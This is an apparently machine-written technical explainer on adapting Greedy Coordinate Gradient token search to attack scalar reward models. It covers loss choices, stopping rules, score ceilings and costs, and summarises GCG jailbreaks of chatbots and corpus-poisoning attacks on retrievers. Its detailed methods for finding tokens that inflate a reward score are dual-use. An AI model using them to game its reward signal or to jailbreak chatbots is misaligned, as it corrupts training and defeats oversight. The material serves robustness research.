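# Coordinate-gradient token search against reward models that output a scalar score

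## How reward models score text and how coordinate-gradient search works

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its developers want responses that people prefer to get higher scores. Reward models matter mostly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Some developers also use a reward model to score several responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one.

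Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) comes from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to comply with requests its safety training would normally make it refuse. GCG searches for a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model splits text into) that makes the model likely to produce a text the attacker chooses. The strings it finds usually read as nonsense. The search needs only a number that depends on the input tokens and a way to compute how that number changes with them, so it can also be run on a reward model. An attacker, or a researcher testing a reward model before anyone trains on it, can use the same kind of search to look for tokens that raise the score without improving the response.

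### From language model to reward model

An ordinary language model computes a hidden state at every token of its input: a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. Its final layer, the unembedding layer, converts that vector into one value for each token in the vocabulary, and those values give the probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach another that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this procedure, and it is still the usual one. The replacement layer is the scalar head. In its plainest form it is linear, as in *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour:

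$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last real token (ignoring the filler that pads a batch of texts to equal length), $\mathbf{w}$ a vector of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant. Some developers use a small neural network instead of this linear head. The head in *OR Else* (2026) has a hidden layer and about a million parameters, compared with 2,049 for a linear head on the same model. The choice makes little difference to an attacker, because gradients pass through either kind.

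Language models of this type use causal attention, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the last token's hidden state as a summary, since no other hidden state depends on the whole response. The last token is usually a special one that marks the end of the text. The head could also produce a number at every other position, but the standard recipe discards those numbers in both training and use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. Qualities such as accuracy or tone can therefore affect the score only through the last hidden state, a single vector that any token in the prompt or response can change.

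The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one that an annotator (a person, or sometimes another language model) preferred. The preferred one is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, derives the training loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that a judge picks A over B with probability $p_A / (p_A + p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any real number, gives

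$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model supplies the values of $r$. Training then lowers the negative log-probability of the choices that the annotators actually made, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

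Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference, 1.5, is the margin for that pair. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the model puts an 82% probability on the annotator's choice, and the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18% and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the margin at 1.5 and the loss at 0.20. Training determines the differences between scores but not the zero point, which is why OpenAI's researchers shifted the bias of the InstructGPT reward model until human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average. The loss also sets no upper limit on scores. It drops to about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and keeps shrinking as the margin grows, without ever reaching zero. A score of 12, for example, is therefore meaningful only in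 comparison with the scores that the same reward model gives to other responses.

Process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution, differ on this point. Developers commonly train them on labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, and the output is a probability between 0 and 1, so an attack can reach a point where the score has almost no room to rise.

### The GCG algorithm

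In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed GCG to make chatbots answer harmful requests. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, then searches for suffix tokens that make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues targeted only this opening because a model that starts by agreeing will probably continue, and because targeting a full answer would require one exact wording when many would work. They didn't target the first word alone because a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

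The loss is the negative log-probability of the target string. If the input, suffix included, is $x_{1:n}$ and the target is the $H$ tokens $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n}, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss used to train language models, but the search lowers it by changing the suffix instead of the weights.

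A token search can't move smoothly, because there is no token halfway between two tokens. Trying every possible replacement at every position and keeping the best is feasible for a single token, but takes far more computation for a longer suffix. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran every token in the vocabulary through ten reward models as a one-token response to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. One of the smaller models gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6 and "murderers" −9.5. The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. With the smaller vocabulary, there are about 2.6 million ways to change one token in a 20-token suffix, and a search needs hundreds of such changes in a row.

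GCG uses the gradient to cut that number down. A language model's input can be written as a set of one-hot vectors, one per position, each as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies each one-hot vector by its embedding table to get the token's embedding, the vector with which the real computation starts. Since everything from there on is differentiable, one can take the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot entries, including the entries that are now 0. *TAO-Attack* (2026) writes this out with the chain rule. For position $i$ and vocabulary token $v$,

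$$g_{v,i} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}_v,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding now at position $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_v$ the embedding of token $v$. A strongly negative value suggests that putting $v$ at position $i$ would lower the loss. One forward and one backward pass fill in this value for every token at every position.

The algorithm then repeats the following steps, here with the settings that Zou and colleagues used in their comparisons.

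1. Run the model on the request, the current suffix and the target string, compute the loss, and take its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient (the "top-k", with k = 256). This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Make 512 copies of the current suffix and change one token in each. Pick the position at random, then pick the new token at random from that position's shortlist.
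4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the exact loss for each.
5. Replace the current suffix with the copy that has the lowest loss.

They ran 500 iterations, which required about 256,000 exact loss evaluations and 500 backward passes. Step 4 therefore uses nearly all the compute.

"Greedy" refers to step 5, where the algorithm takes the best of the 512 copies even when all of them are worse than the suffix it already had. The loss can therefore go up from one step to the next, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) note in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Their version returns the best suffix found along the way instead of the last one.

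An attacker can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. To do this, Zou and colleagues scaled the gradient for each request to unit length, summed the gradients, and chose the swap with the lowest total loss. They added a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them.

The string doesn't have to come at the end, because the algorithm needs only a list of positions that it may change. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the free tokens placed either before or after the request. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prefix had the higher attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet the stated criterion, here a jailbreak according to a GPT-4 judge), at 60% against 45% for the suffix. On Mistral-7B, the suffix did better, at 94% against 71%. With only 100 requests,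 the smaller gaps in their results may be noise, but these two are large and point in opposite directions.

### Why the gradient cannot choose the token

Coordinate-gradient search tests 512 swaps with forward passes because the gradient only estimates the effect of each one. The estimate uses the slope of the loss at the current token's embedding, and the slope can change on the way to the new token's embedding. For example, suppose the loss at a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line between the two embeddings is $3 - 2t + 4t^2$. The slope at the start is −2, so the linear estimate is that the full swap lowers the loss from 3 to 1. The actual loss at $t = 1$ is 5, so the swap raises the loss, which only a forward pass reveals.

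Another weakness of the ranking is that $g_{v,i}$ is a dot product, so a candidate can rank high either because the move to it points in the right direction or because the move is long. *TAO-Attack* argues that GCG therefore favours some large steps that go largely the wrong way, and that the linear estimate is least reliable for these steps. It reports better success rates in fewer iterations after separating direction from length.

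The gradient carries some information about which token swaps will help, but less than the method's name suggests. *ADAPT* (2026) tested this while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. That problem is closer to attacking a reward model than jailbreaking is, because both searches try to raise a single number and have no target string. *ADAPT* recorded the gradient rank of each GCG swap that improved the score. If the gradient accurately predicted which swaps help, these improvements would cluster at the top ranks. Instead, they were spread almost evenly, although the very top ranks occasionally produced an unusually good swap.

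Geisler and colleagues tested the same thing on jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B by replacing the gradient-based shortlist with random swaps. Random swaps did consistently worse, so the gradient helps. But random swaps with a better objective for choosing among the 512 candidates beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. In that experiment, at least, the objective computed in step 4 mattered more than the quality of the shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) also avoids computing the exact gradient. It skips the backward pass and uses linear regression to predict the gradient from the model's hidden states. The predicted gradients reduced attack success somewhat when used to perturb embeddings directly. GCG can tolerate a rougher gradient because it computes the exact loss after making each shortlist.

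### Descent from HotFlip

The idea of reading token swaps off a one-hot gradient is older than GCG. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to fool text classifiers that read one character at a time. In one of their examples, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved a news story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. They described a flip from character $a$ to character $b$ as a vector with −1 in the place of $a$ and +1 in the place of $b$, so that the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

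$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

GCG's ranking leaves out the second term. This doesn't change the order of candidates, because GCG makes a separate shortlist for each position, and the current token is the same for every candidate at that position. The two methods also optimize in opposite directions, with HotFlip raising the loss on the correct label and GCG lowering the loss on the attacker's target text.

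The larger difference is how much each method relies on the estimate. HotFlip chooses flips by their estimated gain and combines several with a beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions and adds up their estimated gains. Unlike GCG, it doesn't measure the exact loss of a whole batch of candidate flips before choosing. With single-character flips, HotFlip fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when the classifier had to give the wrong answer with 90% confidence. Swapping whole words was harder because Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to preserve the meaning. They could build only 41 adversarial examples this way, about 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. GCG avoids that difficulty by changing only tokens that the attacker has added.

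*AutoPrompt* (2020) was the step between the two. To find prompts that draw facts out of a language model, it used the gradient to shortlist k replacements for one token, ran the model on each, and kept the best. GCG differs in drawing its candidates from all positions at once instead of choosing one position beforehand. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model output an exact harmful string, using the same number of forward passes per step. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings for Vicuna-7B and 57% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. This is likely because most positions have no good replacement at any given step, so a method that chooses one position in advance often wastes the step.

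### Reward as a guide and the reward model as the target

Papers that mention both "reward" and "GCG" often describe a different attack from the one covered here. The clearest example is REINFORCE-GCG, by Geisler and colleagues. Like the original GCG, it attacks a chatbot by changing the tokens of a suffix on the user's request, but it replaces the fixed target string with scores from a judge model. At each step the chatbot generates a few replies, and the judge scores each one for harmfulness between 0 and 1. The search then changes the suffix to make replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Geisler and colleagues call the judge's score a reward because the procedure borrows its mathematics from reinforcement learning. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate rose from 35% with the "Sure, here is" target to 73% with REINFORCE-GCG.

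In that procedure, the judge's score weights the chatbot's log-probabilities, so the attacker needs gradients from the chatbot but not from the judge. The attack depends on the judge's accuracy, because the attacker gains nothing from a harmless reply that scores highly. Geisler and colleagues therefore list the judge's errors among the limitations of their work.

When the reward model is itself the target, the attack doesn't need a chatbot. The attacker wants an undeserved high score and changes the reward model's input, usually the response, using the gradient of the score, which runs back through the scalar head and the network to the tokens. After studying single tokens, Christian and colleagues used GCG to find the longer responses that a reward model scores highest and lowest. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) attacks process reward models in a similar way. It takes flawed solutions to problems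 from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and optimises a few extra tokens to raise the score regardless of whether the reasoning holds. Its method is related to GCG but adjusts continuous vectors by gradient steps. A second set of experiments adds a penalty that forces those vectors back onto real tokens.

The one-hot gradients, shortlist, random draw and exact evaluation carry over unchanged to reward models, because they work for any differentiable scalar objective. The cross-entropy loss must be replaced, because a reward model generates no text and so there is no target string whose probability the search could raise.

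## What changes when the objective is a score

To run GCG on a reward model, an attacker needs a loss that falls as the score rises. Let $r$ be the score of the whole attacked text: the prompt, the response and the tokens that the search may change. The simplest loss is the score with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{raw}} = -r$$

The attacker can instead pick a high target score $r^{\star}$ and lower the squared distance to it, as Christian and colleagues did in their GCG runs:

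$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = (r - r^{\star})^2$$

Or the attacker can reuse the Bradley-Terry loss that trained the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, such as the chosen response from a preference dataset or the text before the attack. It stays constant because the search doesn't change the reference.

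With one prompt, these losses nearly always produce the same attack. With several prompts, they can produce quite different ones.

### One prompt

GCG uses the loss twice in each iteration, to make the shortlist and to pick the winner. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the one-hot vectors are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{raw}} = -\nabla r$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = 2(r - r^{\star})\,\nabla r = 2(r^{\star} - r)\,(-\nabla r)$$

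$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\big(1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})\big)\nabla r = \sigma(r_{\text{ref}} - r)\,(-\nabla r)$$

The last line uses the identity $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$. A sigmoid is always positive, and $2(r^{\star} - r)$ is positive when the score is below the target. So each gradient is $-\nabla r$ times a positive number that is the same for every token at every position.

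Suppose the current score is 2, the target is 10 and the reference scores 3. The squared error multiplies the gradient by 16, and the Bradley-Terry loss multiplies it by $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. If two tokens have raw gradients of −0.5 and −0.3, these become −8 and −4.8 under the squared error, and −0.37 and −0.22 under the Bradley-Terry loss. The first token ranks higher in every case, so the shortlist doesn't change. Ciosek and colleagues also rely on scaling preserving the ranking when they rescale the gradient at each position to unit length before ranking tokens.

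The greedy choice doesn't change either. All three losses fall steadily as $r$ rises towards $r^{\star}$, so the copy with the highest score also has the lowest loss. If the three searches draw the same random swaps, they go through the same sequence of suffixes.

Unlike the other two losses, the squared error penalizes candidates that score above the target. With $r^{\star} = 10$ and three candidates that score 9, 10.5 and 12, the squared errors are 1, 0.25 and 4, so the search selects the candidate at 10.5, whereas it would select the one at 12 under either of the other losses. If the current suffix scores above 10, the factor $2(r^{\star} - r)$ is negative, and the shortlist fills with tokens that lower the score. A target that is too low therefore makes a reward model look harder to attack than it is.

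Rounding can also break the equivalence if the code computes the sigmoid first and then its logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 when the attacked text scores about 17 points above its reference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, this happens at a little over 6 points. Beyond that lead, the loss is zero for every candidate and can no longer guide the search. Library functions that compute the log-sigmoid in a single step avoid this.

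The scores also come in steps. Christian and colleagues list the best and worst single tokens for a reward model with 2 billion parameters. To the three decimals printed, the listed scores above 4 are all multiples of 1/32 and those around −9 are all multiples of 1/16, which is exactly the spacing of bfloat16 numbers of those sizes. At a score of 12, a swap that would raise the unrounded score by 0.02 may leave the rounded score unchanged, and several of the 512 copies can tie for best.

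### Several prompts

When the attacker wants one suffix that works on many prompts, the search adds up the losses across those prompts. The multipliers differ from prompt to prompt, so they act as weights.

If the attacked text scores 4 above its reference on prompt A and 1 below its reference on prompt B, a target $r^{\star}$ set 5 above each reference leaves 1 point to gain on A and 6 on B.

| Loss | Weight on A | Weight on B | Ratio |
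|---|---|---|---|
| $-r$ | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Squared error | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 : 6 |
| Bradley-Terry | σ(−4) ≈ 0.018 | σ(1) ≈ 0.731 | about 1 : 41 |

The Bradley-Terry weight is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would still prefer the reference. For A that is 1.8%, so the search gives A almost no weight and focuses on B.

These weights can change which token the search selects. Suppose there are three candidate swaps, P, Q and R, with the effects below. "Lead" means the attacked text's score minus its reference's score. Minimising $-r$ is the same as maximising the sum of the leads, because the references are constant.

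| Swap | Change on A | Change on B | Sum of leads | Squared error | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 37.00 | 1.33 |
| P | +0.8 | +0.1 | 3.9 | 34.85 | 1.25 |
| Q | −0.1 | +0.3 | 3.2 | 33.70 | 1.12 |
| R | −1.5 | +0.6 | 2.1 | 35.41 | 0.99 |

The search selects swap P under the raw score, Q under the squared error and R under the Bradley-Terry loss. Swap R lowers the score by 1.5 points on a prompt where the attack is comfortably ahead and raises it by 0.6 on the one where it is behind. R therefore suits an attacker who counts how many references the suffix beats, but not one who wants the largest average increase, because it lowers the average.

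Part of this difference goes away if the attacker scales each prompt's gradient to unit length, as Zou and colleagues did, because the scaling cancels any positive multiplier. All three losses then give the same shortlist again, as long as every score is below its target, and differ only when the search compares exact losses. An attacker can also set the weights by hand, and Ciosek and colleagues include an optional weight for each prompt in their multi-prompt loss.

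With the squared error, the choice of target also matters. If the target is 100 above each reference instead of 5, the weights in the example become 192 and 202, and the loss behaves almost like $-r$. Using one absolute target for all prompts is riskier because training does not fix the zero point of the scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model may score every response to one prompt 3 points higher than every response to another, even if the responses are no better, and an absolute target would let that offset affect the weights.

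Attacks on search systems have weighted queries equally for some time. A dense retriever is a model that turns queries and passages into vectors and ranks the passages for a query by dot product. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds a junk passage to the collection, with its tokens optimised so that it turns up for many queries. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, maximise the average similarity between the passage and a set of training queries. Much like an attack on a reward model, this maximises a number and has no target text. With equal weights, a query for which the junk passage already ranks first counts as much as one for which it ranks ten-thousandth.

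### Classifiers: a target label but no target string

Text classifiers are an intermediate case between chatbots, where the attack has a target string, and reward models, where it has only a score. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers by replacing the unembedding layer with a classification head, much as one makes a reward model. They then ran GCG with the cross-entropy loss on the attacker's target label.

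For a classifier with two labels, that loss is the Bradley-Terry loss under another name. If the head gives the target label the value $z_t$ and the other label the value $z_o$, then

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_t} + e^{z_o}} = -\log\sigma(z_t - z_o).$$

In an attack on a classifier, the target logit $z_t$ and the competing logit $z_o$ both depend on the attacked text, so the search can make progress by raising $z_t$ or lowering $z_o$. With a reward model, the reference score is fixed, so the search can change only the attacked text's score. A classifier also has an obvious stopping point, because the label flips when $z_t$ exceeds $z_o$.

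Two of the tasks come close to what reward models do. Howe and colleagues built them from a dataset of human preferences. The model is given two conversations and picks the one in which the assistant was more helpful or, in the other task, more harmless. Before any attack, the smallest and largest models they list got between 59% and 71% of these right, compared with at least 98% on spam.

The attack added 10 tokens to each text, with 256 candidates per position and 128 copies per step. Howe and colleagues chose the number of steps for each task so that success rates would not all be near 0% or 100%. They used 10 steps for spam and film reviews but only 2 for the preference tasks, presumably because 10 would have flipped nearly every preference judgement. If so, these judgements are easy to flip, which isn't surprising because the classifier is often close to undecided.

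For comparison, Howe and colleagues ran an attack without gradients. It draws 10 random tokens, checks whether the label flips, and if not, replaces all 10, for up to 1,280 draws. Ten steps of GCG with 128 copies also take 1,280 forward passes on candidates, so the two attacks get the same number of tries on spam and film reviews. On the preference tasks, the random attack gets five times as many tries as GCG. They treat the random attack as the weaker one. It never builds on a partial success, so it mainly measures how easily random tokens flip the classifier's label.

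### Deciding when to stop

With a target string, the attacker can judge the search's progress from the loss. The loss can't go below zero, and a loss of $L$ means that the model produces the string with probability $e^{-L}$, which is about 90% at a loss of 0.1. The attacker can then have the chatbot write a reply and read it.

The stopping rule has to come from outside the search for all three objectives. The raw score has an arbitrary zero point, so no particular value marks success. The squared error reaches zero when the score hits its target, but the attacker made up that target. The Bradley-Terry loss equals $\log 2$, about 0.69, when the attacked text scores the same as its reference, so the meaning of the loss depends on which reference the attacker picked.

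The score of the chosen response is a natural stopping threshold. The attacker adds tokens to the rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. This rule suits a study that reports an attack success rate, but not one that measures how far the score can rise. If the rejected response starts 1.5 points behind, the search ends just after it has gained 1.5 points, even if more search would have raised the score further. The average score inflation (the score after the attack minus the score before) then mostly reflects the initial gap between the two responses.

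Running a fixed number of steps avoids that problem, but then the result depends on how many steps are run. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) measured attack success against the retriever Contriever-ms every 1,000 iterations up to 20,000. More iterations generally made the attack more successful, with the largest gains when the attacker could add only one passage. Howe and colleagues also found that success against classifiers rises smoothly with compute. They fit the log-odds of success as a linear function of log compute, so in their fits the odds grow as a power of compute. An inflation figure without a step count is therefore hard to interpret, and figures from searches of different lengths are not comparable.

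The outside standard also matters in retrieval, where an attack succeeds on a query when the junk passage appears among the top 20 results. Using the HotFlip method and one added passage, Su and colleagues report success on 65.7% of queries against the retriever ANCE on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google search questions. Li and colleagues report 1.0% for the same method, retriever and dataset, despite optimising a longer passage (50 tokens against 30) for more steps (5,000 against 2,000). Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of 10,000 passages, whereas the full collection, as Li and colleagues list it, has about 2.7 million. This difference in size probably explains most of the gap, because the 20th-best of 10,000 passages is much easier to beat than the 20th-best of 2.7 million. Similarly, an attack on a reward model looks stronger when the chosen responses are mediocre.

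### Is the score unbounded?

Many reward models have an upper bound on their score that follows from their architecture, although people often describe the output as unbounded. Neither the training loss nor a sigmoid imposes this bound.

Llama and Gemma models, on which Christian and colleagues' ten reward models are built, apply root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation to the last hidden state before the unembedding layer. If a scalar head simply takes the place of that layer, it receives the normalised vector. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the vector before normalisation, with $d$ entries ($d$ is the width of the model). RMS normalisation divides $\mathbf{z}$ by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_j$:

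$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{g}\odot\frac{\mathbf{z}}{\text{RMS}(\mathbf{z})}, \qquad \text{RMS}(\mathbf{z}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Putting $\mathbf{h}$ into the linear head $r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$ and moving the gains over to the weights gives

$$r - b = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{(\mathbf{w}\odot\mathbf{g})^{\top}\mathbf{z}}{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert} = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\odot\mathbf{g}\rVert\cos\theta,$$

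where $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{z}$ and the gain-weighted head $\mathbf{w}\odot\mathbf{g}$. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

$$|r - b| \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\odot\mathbf{g}\rVert.$$

The code adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero, which only makes the score smaller. The ceiling depends only on the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can compute it without running it.

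If the width is 4,096, whose square root is 64, the gain-weighted head has norm 1.5, and the constant $b$ is zero, then no text can score above 96 or below −96. A response that scores 12 has a cosine of 0.125, which is an angle of about 83 degrees. To double that score, an attack has to turn the response's vector towards the head's fixed direction until the angle is about 75.5 degrees.

The true maximum is lower than this ceiling, perhaps much lower, because the network can't produce a hidden state in every direction. For a suffix of fixed length, the score is also limited because the number of possible suffixes is finite, though far too large to search. If the head is a small neural network instead of a linear layer, the score still has a ceiling because the inputs lie within a bounded region, but the formula for it involves the weights of every layer of the head. If the head comes before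 the normalisation, the argument fails and the score can grow with the length of the hidden state.

An attack can easily raise a dot product if it can lengthen one of the vectors. Li and colleagues compared the vectors of normal and attack passages on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. On Contriever, normal passages had an average length of 1.69 and attack passages 8.51, about five times as long. On Dragon+, a more recent retriever that resisted the attack far better, the averages were 65.65 and 70.87. They suspect that vector length and vulnerability are linked, but leave the question for later work. RMS normalisation prevents an attacker from using vector length against a reward model, because scaling up the last hidden state leaves the score unchanged.

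### What a search costs

Checking whether an attack worked takes less work with a reward model than with a chatbot, because the attacker never has to generate text. To check a jailbreak, the attacker has to generate the chatbot's reply and have a person or a judge model read it. A reward model scores a candidate in one forward pass, and that score is the outcome the attacker cares about.

The cost of the forward passes depends on the length of the text. Howe and colleagues use a standard estimate, in which a forward pass takes about $2ND$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $D$ tokens, and a backward pass takes about $4ND$. A GCG step with $B$ candidates needs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient and $B$ forward passes for the candidates:

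$$2ND + 4ND + 2NDB = 2ND(B + 3)$$

With 512 candidates, the backward pass accounts for about 0.4% of the operations in each step, but it may take a larger share of the running time. Ciosek and colleagues replaced the backward pass in GCG with a prediction that takes little compute, and could then attack 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second, far more than a 0.4% saving would allow. They may have used small batches of candidates, or the operation count may miss delays that matter on real hardware.

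A cache can cut $D$ sharply. Attention is causal, so the model's computation for the prompt and original response doesn't depend on the suffix that follows them. The attacker can process that part once, store the results, and reuse them for every candidate in every step. If the prompt and response have 480 tokens in total, the suffix has 20, and 5 formatting tokens follow it, each candidate requires a pass over 25 tokens instead of 505, about a twentieth as many. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a search of 500 steps, the estimate drops from about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations to about $10^{17}$. The gradient also needs only those 25 positions, since the cached part is constant.

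The saving disappears if the free tokens are at the start of the response, because the model has to reprocess everything after a changed token for each candidate. Howe and colleagues had this problem with classifiers. Their attack with tokens at the start of the text needed so much more compute that they ran it with only one random seed, while they ran the suffix attack with at least three.

Attacks on retrievers can use a shortcut that attacks on reward models can't. The average of a passage's dot products with many query vectors equals its dot product with the average query vector, so an attacker can average the query vectors once and treat the result as a single query. Li and colleagues combined this with batch processing and cut the time for one passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The averaging works because a retriever encodes the query and the passage separately.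 A reward model processes the prompt and the response together, so there is no prompt vector to average, and optimizing a suffix for 25 prompts takes about 25 times as much computation per step as optimizing it for one.

### How well the gradient ranks swaps on a scalar score

Su and colleagues measured how accurately the gradient ranks token swaps on a dense retriever. They compared its ranking with the true ranking, which they obtained by making the swaps and computing the similarity. The gradient ranked the true best swap first 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time.

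The gradient ranks token swaps much better than chance, but not well enough to rely on. A random ranking of a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens would put the best swap in the top ten about once in 3,000 tries. An attacker who always took the gradient's top-ranked swap would miss the best one nine times out of ten.

GCG shortlists 256 tokens per position, which should catch the best swap more often than a top ten would. But it tests only 512 random draws from the 5,120 shortlisted swaps, so any particular swap has just under a 10% chance of being tested. GCG therefore rarely tries the best swap and mostly relies on other good ones.

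Su and colleagues designed their search, AGGD, around this. At each of 30 positions, it takes the 5 tokens that the gradient ranks highest and tests all 150 exactly. If none of them helps, it moves on to the next 5 at each position. The HotFlip version they compare it with picks one position at random and tests the top 150 tokens there. In 400 trials on Contriever, the AGGD shortlist contained the best candidate any method found more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the HotFlip shortlist. So the tokens just below the top at one position usually help less than the top tokens at other positions.

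They also ran a version that fills the shortlist with random tokens and still picks the winner by exact similarity. The results for one added passage on Natural Questions, averaged over four runs, show the percentage of queries for which the passage reached the top 20:

| Retriever | AGGD | HotFlip | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 92.5 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 63.5 | 58.4 | 32.5 |
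| ANCE | 80.9 | 65.7 | 31.0 |
| DPR-mul | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DPR-nq | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

How much the gradient helps depends heavily on the model under attack. On Contriever, random swaps achieve most of the success rate of gradient-guided swaps, while on ANCE the gradient more than doubles the success rate. On the two DPR retrievers, no method works well with a single passage.

The 2025 reproduction by Li and colleagues repeated an earlier HotFlip attack on the same five retrievers, but did not repeat the measurement of ranks. Most of its results were close to the originals. On Contriever, one passage reached the top 20 for 80.1% of Natural Questions queries, against 84.2% in the original. The exception was Contriever-ms, where the reproduction got 48.4% and the original reported 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original figure, but got no reply when they wrote to ask.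 Passages optimised against one retriever almost never worked on another, with most success rates at 0.0%, so the features the gradient picks up are largely specific to the model that supplied it.

The figures from Su and colleagues are compatible with the finding in *ADAPT* that helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranks. Su and colleagues looked for the single best swap, while *ADAPT* counted every swap that helped. The best swap can rank near the top even if other helpful swaps appear anywhere on the shortlist.

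On jailbreaks with a target string, GCG worked about as well with the predicted gradients of Ciosek and colleagues as with exact gradients. On Qwen2.5-3B, the attack succeeded on 50.9% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with predicted gradients and on 49.4% with exact ones. On Llama-2-7B, the figures were 19.4% and 17.2%. Both differences are well within the margin of error. A single random suffix, with no search, succeeded on 5.9% of prompts on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama-2-7B.

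None of these numbers comes from a reward model. The five retrievers that Su and colleagues attacked are all about the size of BERT-base, which has roughly 110 million parameters, whereas the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied have 2 to 27 billion. The linear estimate behind the ranking could be more or less accurate in models that much larger. An attacker can check this on any reward model by scoring every token in the vocabulary at one position and comparing the results with the gradient's ranking. With a 128,000-token vocabulary, this takes only as many forward passes as 250 steps of GCG.

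## Constraints that keep the original response in place

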